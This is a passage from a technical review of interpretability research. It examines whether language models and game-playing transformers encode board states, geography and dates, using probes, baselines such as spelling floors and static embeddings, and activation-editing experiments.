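Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and cautions that larger models may handle missing continents better. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They chose pairs of places far apart on an axis such as latitude, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added up the differences to get a direction for that axis, without training a probe. They then scored other places by how closely their vectors pointed in that direction. With two pairs per axis, the scores from Google's text-embedding-004 correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude on a list of well-known places.

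Four labelled places don't give enough information to locate every country, so some of the geographical order must already be in the vectors. This partly answers the membership objection, but the order is coarse, and the method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York. With news articles from 2020 to 2025, the method sorted days between its labelled examples but failed on days outside their range, much as Barenholtz's probes did.

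*The Other Mind* (2025) probed Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with up to 72 billion parameters for the distance between two years. This target differs from the date of an event because both years appear in the prompt, so the model can work out the distance without recalling when anything happened.

### Stored facts and changing states

Gurnee and Tegmark write that decoding places and dates from a model "does not imply that the model actually uses these representations". They adjusted single neurons, which had some effect on the dates the model predicted. They "conjecture, but do not show" that places and dates underlie a fuller causal model that the language model uses for inference and prediction.

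These results also differ from the board-game results because a city's location is fixed. A language model can store Lyon's location during training and retrieve it in every prompt, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out the colour of the disc on D4 again after every move. Held-out Othello games are also new to both the network and the probe, but held-out cities are new only to the probe, since the language model has almost certainly trained on text about any place with thousands of Wikipedia readers. High scores on cities are therefore evidence of recall, and only weak evidence that a model can work out a situation it has never encountered.

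Besides reciting locations, a model that behaves robustly in geography should at least give answers that agree with one another. If it answers that one town is east of another, it should also answer that the first is not west of the second. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on such pairs of opposite relations and found low consistency alongside moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

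The answers should also be accurate at the level of detail the question requires. Knowing the country is enough to tell that Lyon is north of Nairobi, but not that it is north of Marseille. In *GPSBench* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro matched coordinates to the right country 96.5% of the time and to the right city 23.0% of the time. Cities are harder to guess, so some drop is inevitable, but a model that identifies countries well may still be useless for identifying cities.

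Handling places that the training text doesn't cover is harder. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates, withholding whole regions of each city from training. Coordinates written as text gave the best recall of the training locations, but a continuous numerical code for location worked better in the withheld regions.

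Researchers can control this more tightly with invented places. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained transformers on geometric problems about 5,075 real cities, then added 100 fictional ones through further training. Some kinds of problem made it harder for the models to integrate the new cities with the old. In a similar artificial world, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models on problems whose cities were either all inside or all outside the Americas, then tested them on problems that mixed the two.

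Giving directions is the task most like tracking a board game. If someone leaves Lyon, drives 100 kilometres south and turns west, the model must compute their position from the journey and update it at the next turn. To give a usable route, the model must also represent which roads connect and which are closed, and none of the probes above tested for that.

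## How much of a probe's score the input already explains

A probe that predicts a city's latitude from a model's activations might succeed because the model encodes where the city is, because the probe learned the task during its own training, or because the city's name is enough to predict the answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare the probe's score with a baseline.

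### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried about what probes learn during their own training. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for each word's part of speech. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe should only be able to learn these random labels by memorising the one for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

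A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising and hardly better at grammar. When Hewitt and Liang cut the layer to 10 units, accuracy on the random labels fell to 80.6% while accuracy on the real ones stayed at 97.2%.

A weakness of control tasks is that they assume a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe got 74.5% of random labels right, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually encode which word is present, and that is enough to predict a label that depends only on the word.

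Shuffled labels are also very easy to beat in geography. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the coordinates of 3,527 cities and measured how much smaller a probe's error was with the real ones. No probe can predict a shuffled coordinate for a city outside its training data, so any geographical clue will beat this control. Their comparison with Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings, was more demanding. With a hidden-layer probe, the error reduction was 67% for Word2Vec, 59% for BERT-large, the best transformer, and 42% for GPT-2. With a linear probe, it was 56% for BERT-large and 50% for Word2Vec. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so none of these models located cities well. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to model size, since the largest model in that study had about 345 million parameters, but they didn't test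 static embeddings on their own, larger datasets.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same state directly from the input. They mention geography as a case that needs more work, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of it.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg offers a way to measure how far a probe goes beyond the input. The researcher first chooses a simple description of the input, such as the spelling of a name. The floor is the best score a decoder can reach from that description, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the whole input. The headroom is the gap between them, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

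$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a probe scores 0.8 and the ceiling is 1. If the floor is 0.2, the probe recovers 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling, but if the floor is 0.75, it recovers only 20%. If the floor is 0.9, the normalised score is negative because the probe does worse than a decoder without access to the model.

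For a continuous target $T$ and a simple description $O$, the floor is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The floor is the share of the variation in $T$ that $O$ explains. Garg estimates it by training several decoders on $O$, including ridge regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees, and scoring the best of them on held-out examples. A better decoder could raise the floor, so the estimates tend to be too low and the normalised scores too high. For the published studies of language models, Garg doesn't know the ceiling and sets it to 1, which lowers positive normalised scores, so the normalised scores for these studies are approximate.

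The result also depends on which description the researcher calls simple. Garg recommends choosing it before looking at the probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting a series of increasingly rich descriptions.

### Othello without the flips

The ceiling for Othello is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg generated 1,000 new random games for the Othello-GPT network trained on random games, sampled eight positions from each, and kept positions from the same game on the same side of the training-test split. The decoders that set the floor received three descriptions of the moves, each including the one before.

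| Description of the moves | Floor, colour labels | Floor, relative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 62% | 62% |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, and its distance from the latest | 66% | 66% |
| Also who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago | 80% | 81% |

The richest description represents a board on which discs never flip. Early in a game, this is nearly the true board. After C4, C3 and F5, the earlier example, the disc on D4 has flipped twice and is white again, so only E5 has the wrong colour. More flips have occurred by later positions. Over Garg's whole sample, 46% of squares are empty, and the decoder gets nearly all of those right. It gets the colour right on 64% of the occupied squares, so it is right on about 80% of all squares.

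The linear probe for black, white and empty reached only 74%:

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30$$

If this probe identified every empty square, it must have classified only 53% of the discs correctly, which is little better than chance. This is expected from a network that encodes discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than as black or white.

Activations could still add information when a probe's score is below the floor, because they may contain some information about flips while lacking some about who placed each disc. Garg checked this by giving a linear probe both the activations and the description. Adding the activations left accuracy at 77% for colours but raised it from 81% to 99% for relative labels.

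With relative labels, a linear probe recovered 92% of the headroom from the activations alone. Garg points out that a description with rules of thumb for guessing flips would set a higher floor. But the relative probe gets fewer than one square wrong per board, and rules that matched it would come close to simulating the game.

Garg's nonlinear probe for colours reached 89% accuracy and recovered only 45% of the headroom. This probably understates how much colour information the model holds, because Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study. With an error of 1.7%, the original nonlinear probe would recover about 90% of the headroom above a floor of 80%.

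### What a name gives away

For places and dates, Garg's simple description is the spelling of the name, measured by how often each sequence of two, three or four characters occurs in it. A decoder can learn from labelled examples that names ending in "-shire" tend to be English, and the dataset contains strings such as "Iowa's Dallas County" that make the answer almost explicit. The table gives the spelling floors for Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets and the share of the headroom that their Llama-2 probes recovered.

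| Dataset | Spelling floor ($R^2$) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling accounts for about two-thirds of the raw score on world places, but the probes also recover most of the remainder. For New York City, the larger model's score is within the margin of error of the floor, and the smaller model's score is below the floor. Place names in the city often contain a borough or a street number, so the larger model may score better only because it uses these clues better, not because it has begun to represent the city's layout.

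The low floor for entertainment may be due more to how the examples were split than to the titles. All of an artist's works fall on the same side of the split, so a decoder can't learn an artist's dates from some titles and apply them to others. Places in New York are similarly grouped by building complex, but borough names recur across complexes, so a decoder can still learn from them.

### Static word embeddings

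Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about places, and spelling doesn't capture the information in that text. Barenholtz tested how much of the decoding word associations alone can explain. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe that Gurnee and Tegmark used, on their datasets of world places and historical figures. With three public sets of vectors, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

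These scores are slightly below Garg's spelling floors for the same datasets, even though the vectors summarise billions of words. Garg allowed nonlinear decoders, and averaging the vectors loses a lot of information, so neither study measures the highest score that simple information could achieve.

Averaged vectors also can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained to predict the words around links to that article. The table compares the methods on the places and people that have such a vector. The order columns give within-group correlations, as in the previous section, with latitude before longitude.

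| Source of the vectors | Coordinates ($R^2$) | Median error | Order within countries | Year of death ($R^2$) | Median error | Order within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years | 0.14 |
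| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years | 0.12 |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. On coordinates, their $R^2$ matches Pythia's, but their median error is twice as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so placing a few locations on the wrong continent can cancel out greater accuracy on all the others. Pythia apparently locates most places more precisely than the article vectors do but makes some very large mistakes.

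The words used with a place name can indicate where the place is, because people write about different regions differently. In GloVe, names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", western ones to American universities such as Purdue, and southern ones to words such as "dengue". Karkada and colleagues found that this kind of information is very redundant. Even after they deleted all statistics on how often the names of months occur together, the resulting word vectors arranged the months in a circle. Words like "ski" occur more often with December than with August, and enough such words determine the order of the months. Karkada and colleagues expect a similar argument to hold for geography.

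Barenholtz then tested whether the Llama-2 probe relies on the same information. He predicted the activations from the static word vectors with a linear map, subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed at most a third of the activations' variance, but $R^2$ for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions barely changed $R^2$.

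Most of this shared information is about which country a place is in. When Barenholtz removed only what the country label could predict, $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less. When he instead replaced each of the original probe's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, $R^2$ rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The original probe's distinctions within countries therefore reduced its accuracy overall.

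A new probe trained after the removal of country labels ordered places within countries better, with the correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 mentioned earlier. Removing the static word vectors' contribution as well lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the local order in Llama-2 is not linearly predictable from static word vectors. It could still come from richer word associations, and Barenholtz didn't repeat the removal with the article vectors. For historical figures, removing the static word vectors' contribution reduced an already weak correlation within centuries from 0.13 to 0.03.

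### Continents left out of the probe's training

On continents left out of the probe's training, Pythia and all the static vectors that Barenholtz tested this way did worse than a constant guess, as Llama-2 had. If language models had a map and static vectors had only word associations, the language models should have done better on these continents. For latitude, the article vectors scored highest, with an $R^2$ of −0.03 against −0.22 for Llama-2. The language models did do better on historical periods left out of training, where Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

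These failures seem to conflict with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes put a missing country in roughly the right direction. Part of the explanation is that a missing continent is a much larger gap than a missing country.

The two studies also scored different things. Gurnee and Tegmark looked at direction and relative closeness, while Barenholtz measured errors in absolute coordinates. A probe that placed Cairo, Nairobi and Cape Town all exactly 40 degrees too far north would get their relative positions right, but its $R^2$ for the three latitudes would be about −1.3.

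It is harder to say whether the relative order that carries over to a country left out of the probe's training data is evidence of a map. French places share vocabulary with Belgian and Swiss ones, so static vectors might also put them in roughly the right direction. Barenholtz didn't leave out individual countries, so we don't know how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result static vectors would reproduce.

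### Replies on behalf of the models

Llama-2's advantage over static vectors is real, even though the comparison is in some ways unfair to it. Each article vector is already tied to the right place, while Llama-2 has to work out which place a name refers to. The article vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Much of Llama-2's accuracy comes from its own processing. When Barenholtz averaged the model's input vectors over all the tokens of a name, before any layer had changed them, $R^2$ was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at a later layer.

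A high floor also doesn't show that a model lacks a state. Garg's clearest example comes from probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations. Simple word counts predict these with 92% to 98% accuracy, because the conversations in the dataset were written to reveal them. The best published probes are about as accurate. A probe has almost no room to do better than word counts, so the scores don't show whether the model represents its user. Similarly, the low scores for New York City don't show whether a map exists there.

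One could also object that word associations and maps are not mutually exclusive. A model has to learn geography from text, and if word statistics produce vectors arranged like a map, the model may use that arrangement. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models compute with such geometric structures, for example to add numbers. Barenholtz accepts that Llama-2's remaining advantage could reflect either better word associations or something of a different kind.

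Neither study tests whether a model uses what the probe reads. Floors only help researchers decide which states are worth testing for use.

### When scores fall on unfamiliar data

If a probe's score drops on unusual inputs, it is tempting to conclude that the model's representation has broken down. Garg shows that this can be wrong, using small transformers trained on a statistical task. Each example lists the results of several studies of the same effect, together with each study's sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, the noise due to its limited sample. The true effect also varies between studies by an amount $\tau^2$, which the network doesn't receive. To estimate the overall effect well, it should infer $\tau^2$ from how much the results disagree and give each study the weight

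$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Garg probed the networks for the logarithm of the total weight. The floor is how well the sampling variances alone predict this value, and the ceiling is how well the results and variances predict it together. Garg could calculate both exactly. The studies in the unfamiliar examples were much noisier, with sampling noise typically making up 71% of the variance instead of 31%.

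| Largest network | Familiar data | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe ($R^2$) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the best score achievable from the input fell just as sharply, because noisy results contain less information about $\tau^2$. The network therefore still represented about the same share of what could be inferred.

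The squared error of its predictions rose twelvefold on the noisier studies. The error had been within 3% of that of an ideal estimator given $\tau^2$ on familiar data, but was about twice the ideal estimator's on the noisier studies. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since $\tau^2$ can no longer be inferred from the noisy data. The normalised score stayed stable despite the larger errors, so researchers can't treat a stable score as a sign of robust behaviour.

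This explanation for a falling score does not apply to Othello. However strange the opening, the moves still determine the board, so the ceiling stays at 1. If a probe becomes less accurate on unusual games, either the network's representation has become worse or the probe no longer fits it. The floor can still change, because in a game with few flips, knowing who placed each disc is almost enough to reconstruct the board. For networks trained on a mixture of Othello variants, the ceiling may be below 1 because the same moves can lead to two boards. This could partly explain why probes on those networks were somewhat less accurate.

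### Which decoding claims survive

The best-supported claim is that the Othello-GPT network trained on random games linearly encodes each square of the board as mine, theirs or empty. The probe for this encoding scored far higher than any decoder that did not compute flips. The claim that the network encodes colours linearly fails.

Neither Garg nor Barenholtz tested chess. Karvonen compared his probes with probes on untrained networks, which got about 75% of squares right, but a decoder that recorded the last piece to land on each square might do considerably better. This would probably not overturn his result. Even if the decoder got 90% of squares right, the 99.6% achieved with the larger Chess-GPT network would close 96% of the gap between 90% and 100%.

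For general language models, the evidence supports a more modest claim than a map of the world. Llama-2's activations contain more information about where places are than spelling or static word embeddings can explain, including some about how places are arranged within countries, but the published scores mainly reflect knowledge of the right country. The evidence for a map of New York City doesn't hold up once the input is accounted for. The score for year of death seems to reflect knowledge of the right century, and the article vectors reproduce almost all of it. Scores for the release dates of songs, films and books are well above what spelling alone achieves, but Barenholtz didn't compare them with scores from static vectors.

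## Editing an internal state and watching the output

A probe may decode a state with accuracy well above the baseline even if the network doesn't use that state to produce its output. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, take this objection from a 2020 paper by Ravichander and colleagues. It applies to all the decoding results so far.

One way to test for use is the removal method mentioned earlier, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. After deleting a probe's direction from the activations, the researcher trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the process. If $w$ is a direction of length 1, each deletion turns the activation vector $x$ into

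$$x' = x - (w^\top x)\,w$$

When we delete information from the network's internal state, a drop in performance can be hard to interpret. Suppose we delete all information about the colour of D4 after the moves C4 and C3. The rules don't specify which moves are legal when a disc has no colour, so we have no correct output to compare with the network's. If the network gets worse, it may have needed the colour of D4, or the deletion may have damaged something else. If we instead edit the state to make D4 black, the rules determine which moves are legal, and we can check the network's output against them.

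### Steps of an edit

Li and colleagues start by choosing a game, a square and a new label for the square. They run the network up to a chosen layer and adjust the residual stream at the latest move until the probe reads the new board. If $B'$ is the edited board and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from it, each small adjustment is

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

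where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The next layer then processes the edited vector, and they edit the result again, up to the last layer. The repetition is necessary because later layers also read the vectors at earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one of their examples, a single edit changed the disc on C4 and the next layer changed it back. After further edits, the change persisted.

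To score an edit, they count the legal moves on the edited board, take the same number of top predictions from the network, and add up the wrong moves and the missing ones. The total is always even, because each wrong move takes the place of a legal one. If D4 turns black in our example, five moves are legal: B2, C2, E6, F5 and F6. An unedited network that still ranks C2, D3, E6 and F5 highest, followed by another illegal move, makes four errors, because D3 and the fifth prediction are illegal and B2 and F6 are missing.

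### Othello edits

Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler edit. Because they had found linear directions for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", they only needed to add one of them to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{mine}}$$

Both groups edited the network trained on random games. The table gives the average number of errors per position.

| Edit | Study | Without edit | With edit |
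|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove the "just flipped" signal from a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

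Since errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 errors per position means that at least 94% of the edited positions had none. The network must also have added newly legal moves to its top predictions, because only removing moves that were no longer legal would leave errors.

The network can't have memorised which moves are legal on an unreachable board, because no legal game produces one. Erasing a disc is a similar test, because every move adds exactly one disc and a board with one missing can't match the number of moves played. The results on these boards suggest that the later layers apply something close to the rules of Othello to whatever board they receive. However, each of these boards differs from a real one by a single disc, and the legality of a move depends only on the lines through its square, so most of the lines on an impossible board can still be familiar from training.

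Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much the network's top prediction changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also had large effects, which is what you would expect if it predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, investigated which layers' representation of the board affects a network's output. They trained their own networks on random games and edited one layer at a time. For each of 50 games, they took two possible next moves and edited the activations after one move to represent the board after the other. They then measured how similar the network's move scores became to those it would give for that other board. They reported cosine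 similarities rather than error counts, so their results aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, the probe was 99.5% accurate but the edits had no visible effect. The copy of the board in these layers no longer affects the moves, presumably because earlier layers have already used it. The edits also failed in a one-layer network whose moves were legal about 95% of the time. Its probe accuracy was about 91%, similar to that of the larger network's first layer and only about halfway from Garg's floor of 81% to 100%. The edits may have failed there because the network never represented the board accurately enough to use it.

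Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics late in the game. Nanda and colleagues had found a hint of this, since the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. But their edits after move 30 still removed most of the errors, so the late-game network responds to the board when an edit reaches enough layers, even if it also uses surface statistics.

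### Chess edits

Karvonen deleted pieces from the internal states of both Chess-GPT networks. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five moves. He left the record of the game unchanged. The table shows how many of the moves were legal on the real board and on the board without the piece.

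| Network | Legal on real board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

This test is less demanding than the Othello one. The unedited networks score about 41% mainly because they often move the missing piece. An edit that only stopped them moving it would make most of their moves legal, even if the rest of the network did not represent the square as empty.

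The scores on the real board give some evidence that the edits had a fuller effect. For the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to the square that a deleted pawn had occupied. But the edits were far from perfect. About 8% of moves were illegal even on the edited board, compared with 0.1% in normal play, and in one example deleting a pawn also made the other pawns harder to decode.

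The choice of layer mattered a great deal. With an edit at a single layer of the smaller network, the share of legal moves on the edited board ranged from 7.7% for the first layer to 85.5% for the best one. The first figure is far below the 41% without any edit, so an early edit does real damage. Karvonen also tried many edit strengths in each position and found one that gave legal moves about 98% of the time, but this procedure needs to know the legal moves in advance. (He used similar vectors to change the networks' estimate of player skill.)

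Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the deletion test on a much larger scale in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. Their 12-layer network was trained on 94 million games and writes moves as pairs of squares. They measured how much probability it gave to next tokens that could be part of a legal move. Without edits, this was 99.7% when legality was judged on the real board and 41.0% when it was judged on the board with a piece missing. Using a linear probe to delete the piece from the network's internal state raised the second figure to 88.8%. The score covers only the next token, usually one square, so it doesn't check complete moves.

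Davis and colleagues' most useful addition is a control for the size of the edit. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, while the probe's vector left it unchanged in 0.05%, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit. They also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These edits barely improved on the 41% baseline. If they had tried only this method, they might have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the board.

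Davis and colleagues also describe an edit that moves two pawns. After White's e2e4 and Black's d7d5, the network gave 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the activations to put Black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead, which leaves White's e4 pawn without a legal move. After the edit, the network gave 76% probability to moving the pawn on d2. That move is legal, but the edited board is the very common position after e2e4 and e7e5, where human players usually bring out a knight. The edit seems to have changed which moves the network treated as legal without fully reproducing its normal behaviour in that position.

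For other chess models, evidence from gradients points against causal use of the decoded board, as the section on adversarial search explains.

### Place and date edits

Gurnee and Tegmark edited single neurons in Llama-2-7B instead of probe directions. One neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous work "was written in 19", so that the next digit would indicate the decade, and fixed the neuron at a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for one song, one film and one book. They used nine other neurons from the same layer as a comparison.

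They also set two place neurons and two date neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed for each the ten contexts in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's loss rose most. For one place neuron, seven of the ten tokens to be predicted were codes for tropical climates. For the other, most were "Europe", "Western" or "Southern". The largest increase in loss, about 2.1, cuts the probability of the right token to about an eighth of its original value. These are the worst cases from a large amount of text, so they don't show how much the neurons matter on average. A model that has only labels such as "tropical" and "European" could also produce the place results. For the date neurons, most of the contexts were titles of songs and albums, and only two of the 20 involved the digits of a year.

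Chen and colleagues edited the internal representations of cities' locations in DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). In their first test, they trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. They then adjusted an earlier layer so that the coordinates decoded by a probe moved closer to the city's true coordinates. The classifier became more accurate after this edit, and less accurate when they moved the decoded coordinates away from the true ones. Random changes had no effect. This shows that the edited information reaches the last layer, but not that the model itself uses it, because the classifier was trained separately.

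They also tried to relocate cities. When they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the answer.

Chen and colleagues' second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". Moving the city's activations towards its true location raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. Moving them away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. They suggest that the model's accuracy was already close to its best, so extra precision could hardly help, while losing the location greatly reduced accuracy.

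The collapse could also have happened because the harmful edit created activations unlike anything the model normally produces. The edit isn't aimed at any particular place, and it lowered the correct country's score by 9.25 on average. If other scores stayed the same, this would cut the correct country's odds by a factor of about 10,000. It would have been more convincing if the model had answered "Argentina" after the edit to Tokyo, but it didn't, even with the classifier.

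None of these geographical edits tests for an internal map very closely. Both of Chen's tests require the model to identify the country, which it could do from country labels alone. A stricter test would change a town's encoded location within the same country and check whether the model's answers about distances, directions and neighbouring towns all changed to match.

### When edits fail on readable states

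Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested how editing depends on the rules of the game. They trained the same eight-layer design on random games under standard Othello rules and three simpler variants. In two of the variants, a player may place a disc on any square next to one of their own. In two, discs never flip. They then changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves and compared the network's predictions with the correct probabilities before and after the change:

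$$\text{edit index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

$d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the distances from the predictions to the old and new answers, measured only over squares whose legality changes. A perfect edit scores +1, and predictions that still match the old board score −1.

They used three kinds of edit. The first uses a linear probe and the second a nonlinear one, much as in the earlier studies. For the third, they trained a small network to produce activations from a board, then overwrote the residual stream at one layer with its output. The decoding columns give the share of a simple guesser's errors that a linear probe avoids.

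| Rules | Decoding from moves | Decoding from network | Linear edit | Nonlinear edit | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board is easy to decode in all four networks, but edits work reliably only in standard Othello. Edits are unreliable in the last row because the network never has to represent a disc's colour separately from its square. Under those rules, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so the square alone determines the colour. The training games also contain no examples of what would happen if a disc had the other colour. A perfect probe score there is therefore not evidence that the network uses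 the decoded colour, as the decoding score from the moves alone already shows.

The third row is more puzzling, because legal moves in that game do depend on colour. Brodjian and colleagues found that overwriting succeeded, with an index of +0.86, once they trained the overwriting network only on positions after 20 moves. The original failure therefore came from their editing method. The improved method was still fragile, since it worked at nearby points in the game with the same player to move but failed when it was the other player's turn.

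A similar gap appeared in an artificial world of two moving discs seen through a row of light sensors. A linear probe could recover the discs' positions and speeds with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Editing the activations so that the probe read exactly the new position hardly changed the predicted view, but overwriting the activations did change it. Researchers also use linear probes for continuous coordinates in geography, where the direction that best predicts a location may likewise not be one that affects the model's output when edited.

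*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about probe-based edits in general language models. Its alternative method uses no probe and adjusts the activations directly to make one continuation more likely and another less likely. This controls a model more reliably but is a less useful test of a world state, because the edit directly targets the output. The Othello tests edit only the model's representation of the board and check whether the right moves follow.

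### The limits of a successful edit

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, conclude from the linear Othello edits that the board representation "causally determines the model's outputs". The edits support the slightly weaker claim that changing the representation can change the next prediction in the right way. A network may have several routes from the moves to its output, and an edit to one of them can override the others if it reaches enough layers. A successful edit therefore doesn't show how much each route contributes when the model runs unedited.

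An edit supplies the board, so it tests only whether the network can find the legal moves from it. It also skips the step most likely to fail on unfamiliar input, which is working out the board from the moves played. Suppose a network finds the legal moves correctly 99% of the time on any board, but gets the board right only 60% of the time after strange openings. Edits would succeed about 99% of the time, yet after those openings the network would choose moves for the wrong board 40% of the time. Li and colleagues also edited in boards that no legal game can reach, but the network had processed an ordinary game before each edit, so those tests don't show whether it can work out the board from unfamiliar moves.

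Another difficulty is that edits can push activations outside their normal range. Imagine a unit in the network that computes

$$y = \max(0,\; s - 5)$$

where $s$ always lies between −1 and 1 on real games. The unit's output is then always zero. An edit that adds 8 to $s$ switches it on and may change the next move, even though no real game ever uses this route. Conversely, an edit may fail on a state that the network does use, because the edited vector is too unusual for later layers to process.

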